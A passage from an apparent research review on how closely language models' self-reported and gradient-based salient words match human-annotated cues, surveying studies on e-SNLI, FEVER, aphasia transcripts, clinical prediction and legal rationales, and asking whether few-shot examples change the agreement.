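Comparing each annotator's list with the majority choice gives a higher ceiling, because each person's marks helped to decide the majority. For Ana, Ben and Cara, the average is then 0.81. DeYoung and colleagues used this comparison for e-SNLI and found an F1 of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.74. For FEVER, a dataset of factual claims and evidence, members of their team annotated a small sample of 24 documents again and found an F1 of 0.87 against the existing cues.

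Agreement is lower when the label itself is a matter of opinion. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on two hate-speech datasets with Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected score. Annotators reached 0.49 on which words were evidence in the English dataset and 0.62 in the Portuguese one. Muscato and colleagues argue that a majority vote discards real differences in how people read these texts. One alternative is to score each word by the share of annotators who marked it, much as Hummingbird does with its average scores.

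Comparing a model with people is most informative when the same score also compares people with each other. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs as Span Annotators* for marking errors in texts generated from data, and found that models could match the agreement among crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found a clear gap on translation errors. Two rounds of human annotation overlapped with an F1 of 0.45, while four language models reached 0.30 or 0.31 against the human marks. Both papers study errors in a text, not evidence for a label, but they show why a score of 0.30 is hard to judge without knowing how well people agree, since it is a poorer result if people reach 0.80 than if they reach 0.45.

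### Comparing ranked scores

The simplest test of a method that ranks words is the top-1 match, which checks whether annotators marked the highest-ranked word. In the review, both lists start with "dull", so both pass. A random word would pass 25% of the time. List length doesn't affect the test, but it covers only the top word. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a more general measure for comparing two sets of scores, the share of features that appear in the top *k* of both. With *k* = 1, it checks whether both sets have the same top word.

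Kendall's rank correlation, or tau, uses the whole ranking. It looks at every pair of words and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) gives the formula as

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

The result runs from −1, when one ranking reverses the other, to 1, when they are identical. In this version, a pair tied in either ranking adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the denominator. This lowers the maximum score for annotated cues, where most words are tied. The review has 66 pairs of words, but only 27 of them combine a marked word with an unmarked one, so even a perfect ranking would reach only 27/66, or 0.41. Ranking words by the number of annotators who marked them raises the maximum to 0.71. Other versions of tau correct for ties, so a paper should state which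 version it uses.

Tau also weights the order of unimportant words as heavily as the order of important ones. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One method gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the other six words scores rising from 0.01 to 0.06. A second method gives "great" 0.80 and the other words the same small scores in reverse. Both methods score "great" far above the other words, but they put 15 of the 21 pairs of words in opposite orders, so tau is (6 − 15) / 21 = −0.43.

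Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves and gives 0.99 in this case. But a single large score can produce nearly all of the correlation. The choice of measure may matter less in practice than this example suggests, since *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) used tau to compare explanation methods and obtained similar results with Pearson's correlation.

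Another option is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision and recall as words are added one at a time from the top of the ranking. This avoids choosing a cut-off, but it can support the opposite conclusion from a score that uses one. Muscato and colleagues trained one of their BERT classifiers first on the words that most annotators had marked, and then on the words that any annotator had marked. On the English dataset, the span score rose from 0.14 to 0.50, while the area under the curve fell from 0.75 to 0.24.

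### Self-report and gradients in 2024

In 2024 Fayyaz and colleagues measured how well the salient words of five language models agreed with annotated cues on three tasks. They used 300 test items from e-SNLI and 300 from FEVER, where the model decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. The third dataset, MedicalBios, has 100 short biographies of people in five medical occupations, and the model must name each person's occupation.

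The researchers asked each model for its important words using one prompt that left the number of words open and another that asked for exactly as many as the annotators had marked in that text. For the three open models, they also took the same number of top-scoring words from attention weights, gradients and Input×Gradient. The prompts in the paper's appendix contain instructions, the text and the correct label, but no worked examples, so all the self-reports are zero-shot. The experiment shows how much list length and chance can matter, but it cannot show the effect of worked examples.

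The table gives F1 as a percentage. For self-report, the first number is for a list of any length and the second for a list of matched length.

| | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, self-report | 36.4 → 40.1 | 24.7 → 26.2 | 38.1 → 44.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, self-report | 38.6 → 45.7 | 14.7 → 20.9 | 32.6 → 49.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, self-report | 37.7 → 43.1 | 23.8 → 28.8 | 46.5 → 60.0 |
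| GPT-3.5 Turbo, self-report | 43.1 → 46.1 | 22.8 → 34.3 | 43.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, self-report | 51.4 → 52.5 | 29.5 → 43.2 | 53.3 → 60.8 |
| Mistral-7B, Input×Gradient | 40.5 | 36.4 | 40.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, Input×Gradient | 35.4 | 31.0 | 37.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, Input×Gradient | 44.6 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| Random words, matched length | 26.5 | 33.9 | 22.0 |

Asking for the right number of words raised F1 in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. The gain was 1 point for GPT-4 Turbo on e-SNLI and 17 points for Llama-2 on MedicalBios. A gain of this size from adding cue-marked demonstrations to an open-ended prompt could therefore be due entirely to the number of words.

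On FEVER, the self-reports of the three open models scored below random choice, even at matched length. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about the same as random choice, and only GPT-4 Turbo scored clearly higher. The measured methods did little better, with scores between 30.5 and 38.0. The high chance level partly explains these results. A random list with as many words as the annotators marked has an average F1 equal to the share of words they marked, so the chance level on FEVER implies that the cues cover about a third of the text.

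Models can score below chance even when the words they pick are related to the claim. In the FEVER example that Fayyaz and colleagues print, the claim is that the Lincoln–Douglas debates happened in Alton, Illinois, and the annotated cues are "Alton", "on", "October" and "15". A model that looks for important words will probably leave out "on", whereas random choice includes it as often as any other word. Models may also have returned too few words. If a model listed only half the number requested, random choice would give an F1 of about 23 on FEVER, not 34. Fayyaz and colleagues note that prompted models can return the wrong number of words or words that aren't in the text.

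Correcting for chance makes the three datasets easier to compare. GPT-4 Turbo's matched scores correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.35 on e-SNLI, 0.14 on FEVER and 0.50 on MedicalBios. These values are approximate because they are calculated from averages over many texts. FEVER still falls much further behind e-SNLI on kappa than on raw F1, where it scores 43 against 53.

### What happened during fine-tuning

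The three open models did poorly on two of the tasks. On e-SNLI, which has three possible labels, their accuracy was between 31% and 38%, about what guessing would give. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples from e-SNLI and from FEVER, and also on MedicalBios. The training data contained labels but no annotated cues. After each of ten passes through the data, they measured accuracy and cue agreement again.

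Agreement between Input×Gradient and the annotated cues mostly rose with accuracy. On FEVER, the correlation was 0.97 for Mistral, 0.90 for Llama-2 and 0.70 for Llama-3. It was weaker on MedicalBios, where the models were already 83–90% accurate and had little room to improve. Self-report agreement showed no clear trend. Its correlations with accuracy on FEVER were −0.06, −0.36 and 0.86 for the same three models, and on e-SNLI all three were negative.

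The contrast is clearest for Llama-3 on e-SNLI, where fine-tuning raised the model's Input×Gradient F1 from 44.6 to 49.2 but lowered its self-report F1 from 43.1 to 30.0. A gradient measures how the label responds to the words, so learning the task can change it directly. Listing important words is a separate task that the training did not cover. Training on one-word answers may even have made the model worse at producing lists, although the experiment did not test this.

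Each correlation comes from about ten successive versions of one model, so the exact values deserve little weight. The general pattern still matters for prompted models, because a change that makes a model better at choosing labels doesn't necessarily make its lists of important words more like the annotators'.

### Self-report in three languages and on longer texts

Brandl and Eberle first released their paper in 2024. In a later revision, they test Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B, both from 2025, alongside Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. All the prompts are zero-shot. In the sentiment and forced-labour tasks, the model first classifies a text, and the researchers ask for the words that support its answer only if that answer is correct. They then use kappa to score those words against the annotated cues.

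The easiest task was sentiment in single sentences from film reviews, with one set of 263 English sentences and another of 250 in English, Danish and Italian. The models classified nearly all the English sentences correctly. Their kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, but lower for Mistral in Danish (0.32) and Italian (0.31) and for Gemma in Danish (0.33). These prompts capped the number of words, which limited the effect of list length.

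The second task used news articles about forced labour, with an average length of 945 tokens. The model had to decide whether an article contained evidence of a particular warning sign. Agreement varied widely among the four signs that Brandl and Eberle tested:

| Warning sign | Kappa across the four models |
|---|---|
| Abuse of vulnerability | 0.12–0.17 |
| Abusive working and living conditions | 0.19–0.27 |
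| Excessive overtime | 0.21–0.48 |
| Physical and sexual violence | 0.27–0.41 |

Overtime and violence have obvious keywords, such as "hours" and "sexual". For abuse of vulnerability, the words that annotators marked most often included "work" and "workers", which are common throughout the collection. The prompt also set no limit on how much of the article the model could select as relevant, so differences in length may have affected the scores.

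The revision adds a third task, checking claims about climate change against statements from Wikipedia. Here the models marked words in the statements before labelling the claim. Gemma reached a kappa of 0.24 and the other models 0.12–0.18. Agreement was low even among the three annotators, who averaged 0.36 with each other. One claim was that the polar bear population has been growing, with no period or place given, and it was sometimes unclear whether a statement about bears was relevant.

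Gemma had the highest agreement overall, although it was often worse than Llama at classifying the forced-labour articles. Each model's agreement score counts only the texts it classified correctly, so the scores for different models cover different texts. A model that classifies only the easy articles correctly may be scored on cues that are easier to find. A comparison of zero-shot and few-shot prompts would have the same problem if it kept only correct answers, because demonstrations can change which texts a model classifies correctly.

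### Why the two papers favour different methods

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that measured salience usually agrees better with annotators than self-report does. Brandl and Eberle favour self-report, but they compared the methods by faithfulness rather than by overlap with annotated cues. They masked words one after another and measured how quickly the model's preference for its original answer fell. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to.

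In that test, the researchers compared self-report with Input×Gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the model's output score back through the network one layer at a time, dividing it at each layer among the inputs that contributed to it, until every token in the prompt has a share. Masking the self-reported words had the strongest effect, but the researchers had ordered those words to make the model's preference fall as fast as possible, while they kept the words from the other two methods in order of score. When they masked the self-reported words in random order, the effect was smaller, so some of the advantage came from the ordering.

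The measured methods were also at a disadvantage because they could score the whole prompt. Relevance propagation often gave its highest scores to tokens that carry no evidence, such as the start-of-text marker. Self-reports contain only words from the article or review, because the model is instructed to choose from those. Fayyaz and colleagues count only tokens from the input text as salient, which should exclude most of these markers.

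The model's accuracy on the task also matters. Before fine-tuning, self-report agreed with the annotators better than any measured method for all three open models on MedicalBios, where accuracy was high. On FEVER, the measured methods did better for all three, but most of these scores were close to chance. The results on e-SNLI were mixed. Measured salience was clearly better overall only after fine-tuning, when it did better in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Brandl and Eberle did not fine-tune their models and kept only correct answers, so the closest match in the 2024 experiment is MedicalBios before fine-tuning, where self-report also did better.

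The wording of the prompts may have contributed. For MedicalBios, models had to identify words that indicate why the person has the given occupation, which is close to what annotators mark. For e-SNLI and FEVER, the criterion was looser: words that matter to the relationship between two texts.

Kalyvas and colleagues more recently tested part of this on a wider range of model sizes, using ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and e-SNLI. Larger models tended to have higher precision, meaning that a larger share of their edits fell on annotated cues, and the correlation between size and precision was 0.78. This fits GPT-4 Turbo's lead in the 2024 experiment. A gain from demonstrations in a 7-billion-parameter model may therefore not carry over to a larger one, whose zero-shot lists may already be closer to the annotators' choices.

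## How agreement changes when examples are added

A simple way to test whether demonstrations bring the words a model picks closer to the annotated cues is to give the model the same texts with and without demonstrations, then score both sets of words against the same human annotations. Few researchers have done this. Fayyaz and colleagues and Brandl and Eberle asked for salient words only with zero-shot prompts. Most researchers who compared the two kinds of prompt either had the model mark something other than the reasons for a label or scored its list against the features that another model relied on. Their results range from a doubling of F1 to a small fall.

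### Informative words in aphasic speech

The largest effect comes from speech therapy. People with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, may speak fluently and still convey little. Clinicians measure this by asking them to describe a picture and counting "correct information units", which are words that are intelligible, accurate and relevant to the picture. In *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?*, Pittman, Medina-Santos and colleagues (2026) tested whether open models small enough to run on a single graphics card could identify these units. They used 16 descriptions of a drawing of a man rescuing a cat from a tree. Two trained raters had labelled all 1,893 words.

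In this experiment, the model labels cues but makes no prediction about the speaker, so the words it marks do not explain a prediction. The results show only how far examples help a model mark the same words that people mark.

Each prompt contained the definition of a correct information unit, a description of the drawing and a passage of about 16 words, and the model had to label every word. The few-shot prompts also included fully labelled passages from five of the transcripts, and the other eleven transcripts served as the test set. The table compares the zero-shot prompt with a few-shot prompt that used the same examples throughout, averaged over five ways of splitting the transcripts. The last row for each model is calculated from its precision and recall and the share of words that the raters marked (65.5%).

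| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** F1 | 0.620 | 0.817 |
| Precision / recall | 0.784 / 0.513 | 0.714 / 0.955 |
| Kappa | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| Share of words marked | 43% | 88% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** F1 | 0.385 | 0.782 |
| Precision / recall | 0.864 / 0.248 | 0.740 / 0.832 |
| Kappa | 0.125 | 0.270 |
| Share of words marked | 19% | 74% |
| **Mistral-7B** F1 | 0.549 | 0.776 |
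| Precision / recall | 0.739 / 0.437 | 0.703 / 0.867 |
| Kappa | 0.134 | 0.220 |
| Share of words marked | 39% | 81% |

Taking the examples away lowered F1 by 0.20 for Llama, 0.40 for Qwen and 0.23 for Mistral. Most of this drop comes from how many words the models marked. Without examples, Qwen marked about a fifth of the words, and 86% of those were correct. With examples, it marked about three quarters. Since the raters had marked roughly two thirds of all words, marking too many lowers F1 only a little. A program that marked every word would score 0.79, which is higher than the scores of Qwen and Mistral with examples and slightly lower than Llama's.

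A random list of as many words as Llama marked would have an F1 of about 0.52 without examples and 0.75 with them, so Llama's lead over chance fell from 0.10 to 0.07 when examples were added. Qwen's lead stayed at 0.09, and Mistral's fell from 0.06 to 0.05.

The benefit of adding examples looks larger when agreement is measured by kappa, which doubled for Qwen and rose by 0.09 for Mistral but did not improve for Llama. The few-shot kappas varied between splits, with standard deviations from 0.045 to 0.084, so only Qwen's gain is clearly larger than this variation. For comparison, a simple classifier that Pittman and colleagues trained on 924 labelled words from the same transcripts reached a kappa of 0.30.

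The zero-shot prompt may have contained an example. The paper describes a worked example in the instructions and states that the instructions were identical in every version, but it also lists the zero-shot version as having no examples. If the example was there, the comparison is between one worked example and several. The human reference also has a weakness, because the two raters' correlation of 0.985 measures only how closely their counts of units per transcript matched, and they could have reached the same count with different words.

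Choosing separate examples for each passage worked about as well as using a fixed set. Neither approach was enough for a fourth model, Phi-3-mini. Its F1 with the fixed examples ranged from 0 to 0.66 depending on how the transcripts were split.

### Errors and evidence phrases

Kasner and colleagues ran a similar comparison before choosing the prompt for their study of error marking. They used 84 short reports, such as weather forecasts and phone descriptions, that language models had written from data, and they had marked the errors in these reports themselves. The basic prompt contained the guidelines that human annotators received, and a second version added five examples.

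With the examples, F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.25 for Llama 3.3 70B and fell from 0.25 to 0.21 for the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering. A chance-corrected score that also gives credit for near misses rose from 0.13 to 0.18 for Llama and fell from 0.20 to 0.16 for DeepSeek-R1. Llama marked 2.4 errors per text without examples and 2.5 with them, so the number of errors marked does not explain its gain. DeepSeek-R1's developers had already reported that few-shot prompts make it perform worse.

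The guidelines affected Llama's F1 more than the examples did. When Kasner and colleagues removed the detailed guidelines, its F1 dropped from 0.20 to 0.11. In the aphasia experiment, the zero-shot prompt contained the official definition of a correct information unit, so good instructions do not always make examples unnecessary. However, with 84 texts and only one to three marks in most of them, differences of 0.04 or 0.05 could easily change on a new sample.

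Jeon, Yoo and colleagues (2024), in *A Dual-Prompting for Interpretable Mental Health Language Models*, asked a model for evidence for a label, which neither of the previous experiments did. They gave MentaLLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on mental-health text, 162 posts from an online forum together with each writer's level of suicide risk, and asked for the phrases that supported that level. The organisers of a research competition scored the phrases against human highlights. F1 was 0.911 with the zero-shot prompt and 0.917 when the prompt included worked examples. Precision hardly changed, and recall rose from 0.910 to 0.922.

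Those scores look very high because they come from BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the two sets of phrases instead of counting shared words. A phrase scores well if its meaning is similar to that of a phrase people marked, so the scores fall within a narrow range. The model made mistakes such as extracting "This subreddit is a fantastic place" as evidence of suicide risk. A prompt could remove many such mistakes and raise the average only slightly, so a gain of 0.006 is weak evidence that examples make no difference.

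### Kidney injury and another model's features

When no human marks exist, some researchers score a language model against a conventional model trained on the same task. Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) did this for acute kidney injury in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, using 300 hospital admissions. Their conventional model, XGBoost, combines many decision trees and classified 82% of the admissions correctly. For each patient, they recorded the five features with the largest SHAP values, which are the features that had moved XGBoost's prediction most. They then asked Qwen 2.5 7B for a prediction and its own five most important features.

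Agreement here means that two models list the same features. No doctor marked these features, and XGBoost's list shows only what XGBoost used. A language model could reach a correct answer using other information.

The few-shot prompt had four label-only demonstrations, two for each outcome. Dasula and colleagues also tested both prompts with XGBoost's five features for the patient added, along with each feature's importance and whether it raised or lowered the risk.

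| | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Zero-shot with SHAP | Few-shot with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 68.3% | 52.0% | 75.3% |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.145 | 0.204 | 0.658 | 0.741 |
| Same top feature | 2.3% | 1.0% | 37.7% | 82.0% |
| Same direction, for shared features | 60.0% | 44.1% | 99.9% | 100% |

Four examples raised accuracy by 19 points but barely changed the lists. For lists of five, a Jaccard overlap of 0.145 corresponds to about 1.3 shared features, and 0.204 to about 1.7. Two lists of five picked at random from the 50 available features would share half a feature on average, with an overlap of about 0.06. The two models named the same top feature for 7 of the 300 patients when given no examples and for 3 when given four. Chance would give about 6. Agreement on direction also fell, but it was measured only on the few features that appeared in both lists.

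In the zero-shot setting, Qwen was not really classifying patients. Its prediction F1 was 0.000, so it did not correctly identify a single patient with kidney injury, and its 49% accuracy is about what it would get by answering "no injury" every time. If it gave every patient the same answer, there were no differences between its predictions for a list of features to explain. With examples, Qwen became a working classifier, but its lists still had little in common with XGBoost's.

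When the prompt includes SHAP features, overlap mostly measures whether the model repeats them. With these features but no examples in the prompt, Qwen's lists came to share about four of XGBoost's five features, while its accuracy rose by only 3 points. Dasula and colleagues call this shallow adoption. The four examples alone had produced the reverse, improving the predictions while hardly changing the list.

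Adding examples and SHAP features together improved agreement by more than the sum of their separate effects. Dasula and colleagues measure the difference between two rankings as one minus Kendall's tau, ranking any feature missing from a list sixth. Two lists with no features in common score more than 1.5. Qwen scored 1.54 with the zero-shot prompt, 1.40 with examples, 0.88 with SHAP features and 0.38 with both. The score fell by 1.16 with both, compared with 0.14 for examples alone and 0.66 for SHAP features alone. The researchers take this as evidence that examples teach the task and SHAP features direct attention to the right variables. A simpler explanation may be that the examples helped Qwen copy the SHAP list accurately, since the share of patients with a matching top feature more than doubled.

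### Differences too small for their samples

A study of deaths in intensive care seems to show that examples improve agreement. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.3 Instant the records of 435 patients with bleeding in the brain and asked for each patient's probability of dying in hospital. They also asked the model to rank the 18 clinical variables by importance. As in the kidney study, they compared its ranking with that of another model, here the SHAP ranking from an XGBoost model. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.369 (p = 0.13) with the zero-shot prompt and 0.474 (p = 0.049) with examples, so only the second is significant by the usual standard.

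The 435 patients do not make these correlations more precise. The model produced one ranking per prompt for the task as a whole, so each correlation compares two lists of 18 items. With *d* for the difference between a variable's positions in the two lists, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For 18 variables this becomes 1 − Σd²/969, so the difference between 0.369 and 0.474 corresponds to a difference of about 102 in the sum of squares. Suppose two variables are 5th and 12th in both lists. If the language model swaps them, each is seven places out, which adds 49 + 49 = 98 to the sum, nearly the whole difference. Kuo and colleagues asked for each ranking only once, so we can't tell whether repeating the same prompt would have produced such a swap.

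A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of −0.12 to 0.71 for the zero-shot correlation and 0.01 to 0.77 for the few-shot one, which largely overlap. Because both rankings are compared with the same SHAP list, a proper test also has to account for how similar they are to each other, which makes it more sensitive. Even if the two rankings correlated at 0.95, the p-value for the difference would be about 0.16. The published p-values test only whether each correlation differs from zero, not whether the two differ from each other.

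Kuo and colleagues made a second comparison with the same examples, but told the model to reason step by step. The correlation was 0.319 without examples and 0.347 with them. All the examples were of patients who had died, so the few-shot prompt also made the model more likely to predict death. At a cut-off of 50%, its accuracy fell from 64% to 50% because it wrongly predicted death for more of the survivors. Any change in the ranking could reflect the fatal cases in the prompt, and a mixed set of examples might have had a different effect.

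Sample size is also the problem in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), although this study compares models with a human expert. It used ten cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each case, a legal expert and two automatic methods each picked out passages that might explain why the court had found a violation, giving 30 sets. A second expert judged whether each set supported the finding and whether it was sufficient to reach it. Three language models then made the same judgements. Because the models only judged passages chosen by others, their scores show whether they assess explanations as this expert does.

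The few-shot prompts contained the second expert's assessments of four other cases about the same right. The table gives each model's kappa with that expert, without and with those assessments.

| | Sufficient? | Supports the finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | −0.03 → 0.20 | −0.23 → 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.40 → 0.30 | 0.29 → 0.12 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.03 → 0.13 |

Examples seem to raise Gemma's agreement and lower Llama's, but the confidence intervals are too wide to support either conclusion. Llama's kappa for sufficiency has a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.71 without examples and 0.00 to 0.60 with them. The wording of the examples may matter as much as their presence. When Namazov and colleagues replaced the expert's brief comments with a polished version, kappa for support fell from 0.15 to 0.05 for Gemma and from 0.13 to 0.03 for Mixtral.

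### Agreement on right and wrong predictions

Examples can also change average agreement by changing which texts the model labels correctly. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) provides the figures needed to estimate this effect. In the study, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled 300 texts from each of five datasets and quoted the evidence for each label. The prompts contained two cue-marked examples for every possible label, four or six in total. Human annotators had marked the reference evidence, which in some datasets consists of whole sentences.

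| GPT-4's evidence F1 | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack (personal attacks in comments) | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Evidence Inference (effects of treatments) | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| HealthFC (health questions) | 0.37 | 0.29 |

Gemini had almost the same large gaps on WikiAttack and SciFact and hardly any gap on the other three datasets. Where the gap was large, the model's recall stayed high on wrong predictions but its precision fell sharply. On WikiAttack, for example, GPT-4's recall was 0.92 and its precision was 0.18. Elbakian and Carton conclude that wrong labels occur more often with misleading extra evidence than with missing evidence.

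Part of this gap probably comes from the scoring. WikiAttack's annotators marked words only in comments that were attacks. If a model mistakes a harmless comment for an attack and quotes some of it, the quotation matches no annotated words, so precision is zero. SciFact has a similar category for abstracts that contain no relevant evidence.

Elbakian and Carton's zero-shot prompts asked only for a label, so their study cannot show whether examples improve the choice of evidence. Adding examples changed label accuracy by modest amounts, from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 5 across the ten combinations of model and dataset. On WikiAttack, four label-only demonstrations raised GPT-4's accuracy from 74.3% to 77.7%. If its evidence F1 had stayed at 0.85 for correct labels and 0.15 for wrong ones, the higher accuracy alone would have raised the average F1 from 0.67 to 0.69. An accuracy increase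 of 19 points, like Qwen's on kidney injury, would add about 0.14, even if the model chose evidence no better for either correct or wrong answers. Scoring only the texts that the model labels correctly under both prompts would remove this effect.

Even with six demonstrations in the prompt, the version of GPT-4 used for the long articles in Evidence Inference returned no valid quotations for 40% of them. Its F1 scores for that dataset therefore cover only 179 of the 300 articles.

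### Studies that used only one kind of prompt

Several other studies have suitable human annotations but test only zero-shot or only few-shot prompts. *SEER* (Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost, 2025) used zero-shot prompts to test how well 14 open models find the phrases that express emotion in transcribed speech. The best, Qwen3-32B, reached an F1 of 0.67 on single sentences, and no model exceeded 0.41 on passages of five sentences. One common mistake was to pick out obvious emotion words such as "grateful" but miss longer expressions. Adding examples with the cues marked might change this.

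In *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores*, Zhou, Adel and colleagues (2024) measured salience in Vicuna, an early open chat model, with eight examples in every prompt. They compared the results with the words people had marked in 100 tweets and 100 e-SNLI pairs, using average precision, which summarises a ranking much as the area under the precision–recall curve does. Sampled Shapley values scored 0.59 on the tweets and 0.55 on e-SNLI, where random rankings scored 0.44 and 0.48. Attention scored 0.43 on e-SNLI, below the random level. Salience measured from a few-shot prompt can therefore agree with people better than chance, but without a zero-shot run we can't tell whether the examples affected that agreement.

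Combining a zero-shot score from one study with a few-shot score from another would not fill the gap, because the output format alone can change F1 by more than most of the effects above. In *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B mark grammatical errors in several ways. F1 was 0.35 when the model copied out the text with tags around the errors and 0.09 when it gave each error's position in character numbers. They leave the effect of different examples to future work.

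Other researchers have found that examples change what an explanation is about, but they did not score the change against human marks. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), Qwen3-8B assessed patients' risk of dementia from their medical histories. With demonstrations that included written explanations, it mentioned neurological signs or delirium in 80% of cases, compared with 13% when it reasoned step by step without demonstrations. Warnings that another illness might be involved rose from 1% to 40%. This shift from general risk factors to more specific signs may be an improvement, but these percentages do not show whether a clinician would have cited the same points for each patient.

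A model can even explain the example in its prompt instead of the query text it was asked to label. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which tests how well models label speakers' attributes, one version of the prompt had short label definitions and a single example to show the output format. With this prompt, 76% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations for the label "serious" discussed the example instead of the query text. The other three models did not do this. Any score based on words from the query text would show almost total disagreement for such explanations, whatever the reason for the label.

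### When agreement drops without examples

The table collects the comparisons that scored the same material under both prompts. Higher scores mean closer agreement.

| Study | Model | Task | Reference | Examples | Test material | Score without → with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittman and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Mark informative words | Human | Every word labelled | 11 transcripts per split | F1 0.620 → 0.817 |
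| | Qwen2.5-7B | | | | | F1 0.385 → 0.782 |
| | Mistral-7B | | | | | F1 0.549 → 0.776 |
| Kasner and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Mark errors | Human | Five | 84 texts | F1 0.20 → 0.25 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 70B | | | | | F1 0.25 → 0.21 |
| Jeon and colleagues | MentaLLaMA 13B | Quote evidence for a given risk level | Human | Worked examples | 162 posts | BERTScore F1 0.911 → 0.917 |
| Namazov and colleagues | Gemma-2-27B | Judge whether evidence is sufficient | One legal expert | Four assessed cases | 30 sets of passages | Kappa −0.03 → 0.20 |
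| | Llama-3.1-70B | | | | | Kappa 0.40 → 0.30 |
| | Mixtral-8×7B | | | | | Kappa 0.22 → 0.20 |
| Dasula and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | List five features behind a prediction | XGBoost's SHAP values | Four, label-only | 300 admissions | Jaccard 0.145 → 0.204 |
| Kuo and colleagues | GPT-5.3 Instant | Rank 18 variables | XGBoost's SHAP values | Fatal cases only | One ranking per prompt | Spearman 0.369 → 0.474 |

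Agreement fell sharply without examples only in the aphasia study, where the models also marked far fewer words when the examples were missing. The drop was much clearer in F1 than in kappa. The study's models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, its task followed a specialist convention, and its examples showed the correct answer for every word. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which of them are necessary for the drop. The most relevant case for this report is a model listing the words behind its own label, but none of these studies scores such a list against human marks both with and without examples. MentaLLaMA's task comes closest, but its prompt supplied the label.

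## Why examples change which words are marked

Demonstrations can change which words are salient to a model in at least four ways. They can show what annotators count as a cue, correct a bias towards one label, change where in the prompt the model gets information about the task, or clarify which feature of a text determines its label. Several of these may happen at once. Each leads to different predictions about salience, but most researchers who studied them measured only label accuracy, so these predictions are largely untested.

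### Showing what counts as a cue

Annotators follow conventions that a model cannot work out from the task alone, such as whether to mark "weak" or "weak jokes". Unlike label-only demonstrations, cue-marked ones show these conventions. If this is the main reason examples help, cue-marked demonstrations should raise cue agreement a lot and label-only ones only a little. Cue agreement could rise without any change in measured salience.

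The results so far fit this prediction. The largest gains in F1 came from the aphasia study, where the examples labelled every word. In the kidney-injury study, label-only examples improved the predictions but hardly changed the features the model listed. Both studies tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, but their tasks and references differ so much that the comparison is only suggestive.

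A better test would use the same texts throughout and add a control in which the demonstrations mark as many words as the annotators did, but at random. If the random marks raise F1 as much as the annotators' marks do, the model has mainly learned from the examples how many words to list. If only the annotators' marks raise chance-corrected agreement, it has learned which words to choose.

A written definition can also convey a standard. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked nine models to find toxic messages in five datasets, each with its own definition of toxicity. The models followed the definition they were given even when it came from a different dataset. Narrow definitions, which count only attacks on people's race, religion or similar traits, lowered the share of messages labelled toxic by 7 to 12 percentage points, while the broadest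 definitions raised it by 9 to 13 points.

Casanova and colleagues also had each model explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how similar the explanation was to the dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to the definition were more accurate. After controlling for differences between datasets, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was 0.41 with zero-shot prompts, 0.62 when the prompt contained four labelled messages, and 0.25 when it contained the definition. If the four messages had given every model the dataset's standard, the models' earlier notions of toxicity should have mattered less, as they did with the definition. The examples showed only labels, so this result too fits the prediction that label-only demonstrations convey little of the annotators' standard. But it is evidence about labels, since the models did not mark any words.

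### Correcting a bias towards one label

Language models often favour one label regardless of the text. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) measured how much this bias hurt GPT-3 and proposed a correction. To apply it, a researcher replaces the query text with a string that has no content, such as "N/A", and keeps the rest of the prompt. Any preference for a label must then come from the prompt or the model, and the researcher can remove it from the scores for real texts. The table gives the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter version on two tasks, sorting news by topic (AGNews) and questions by type (TREC).

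| Number of examples | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews, uncorrected | 43.9% | 62.1% | 61.0% | 79.1% |
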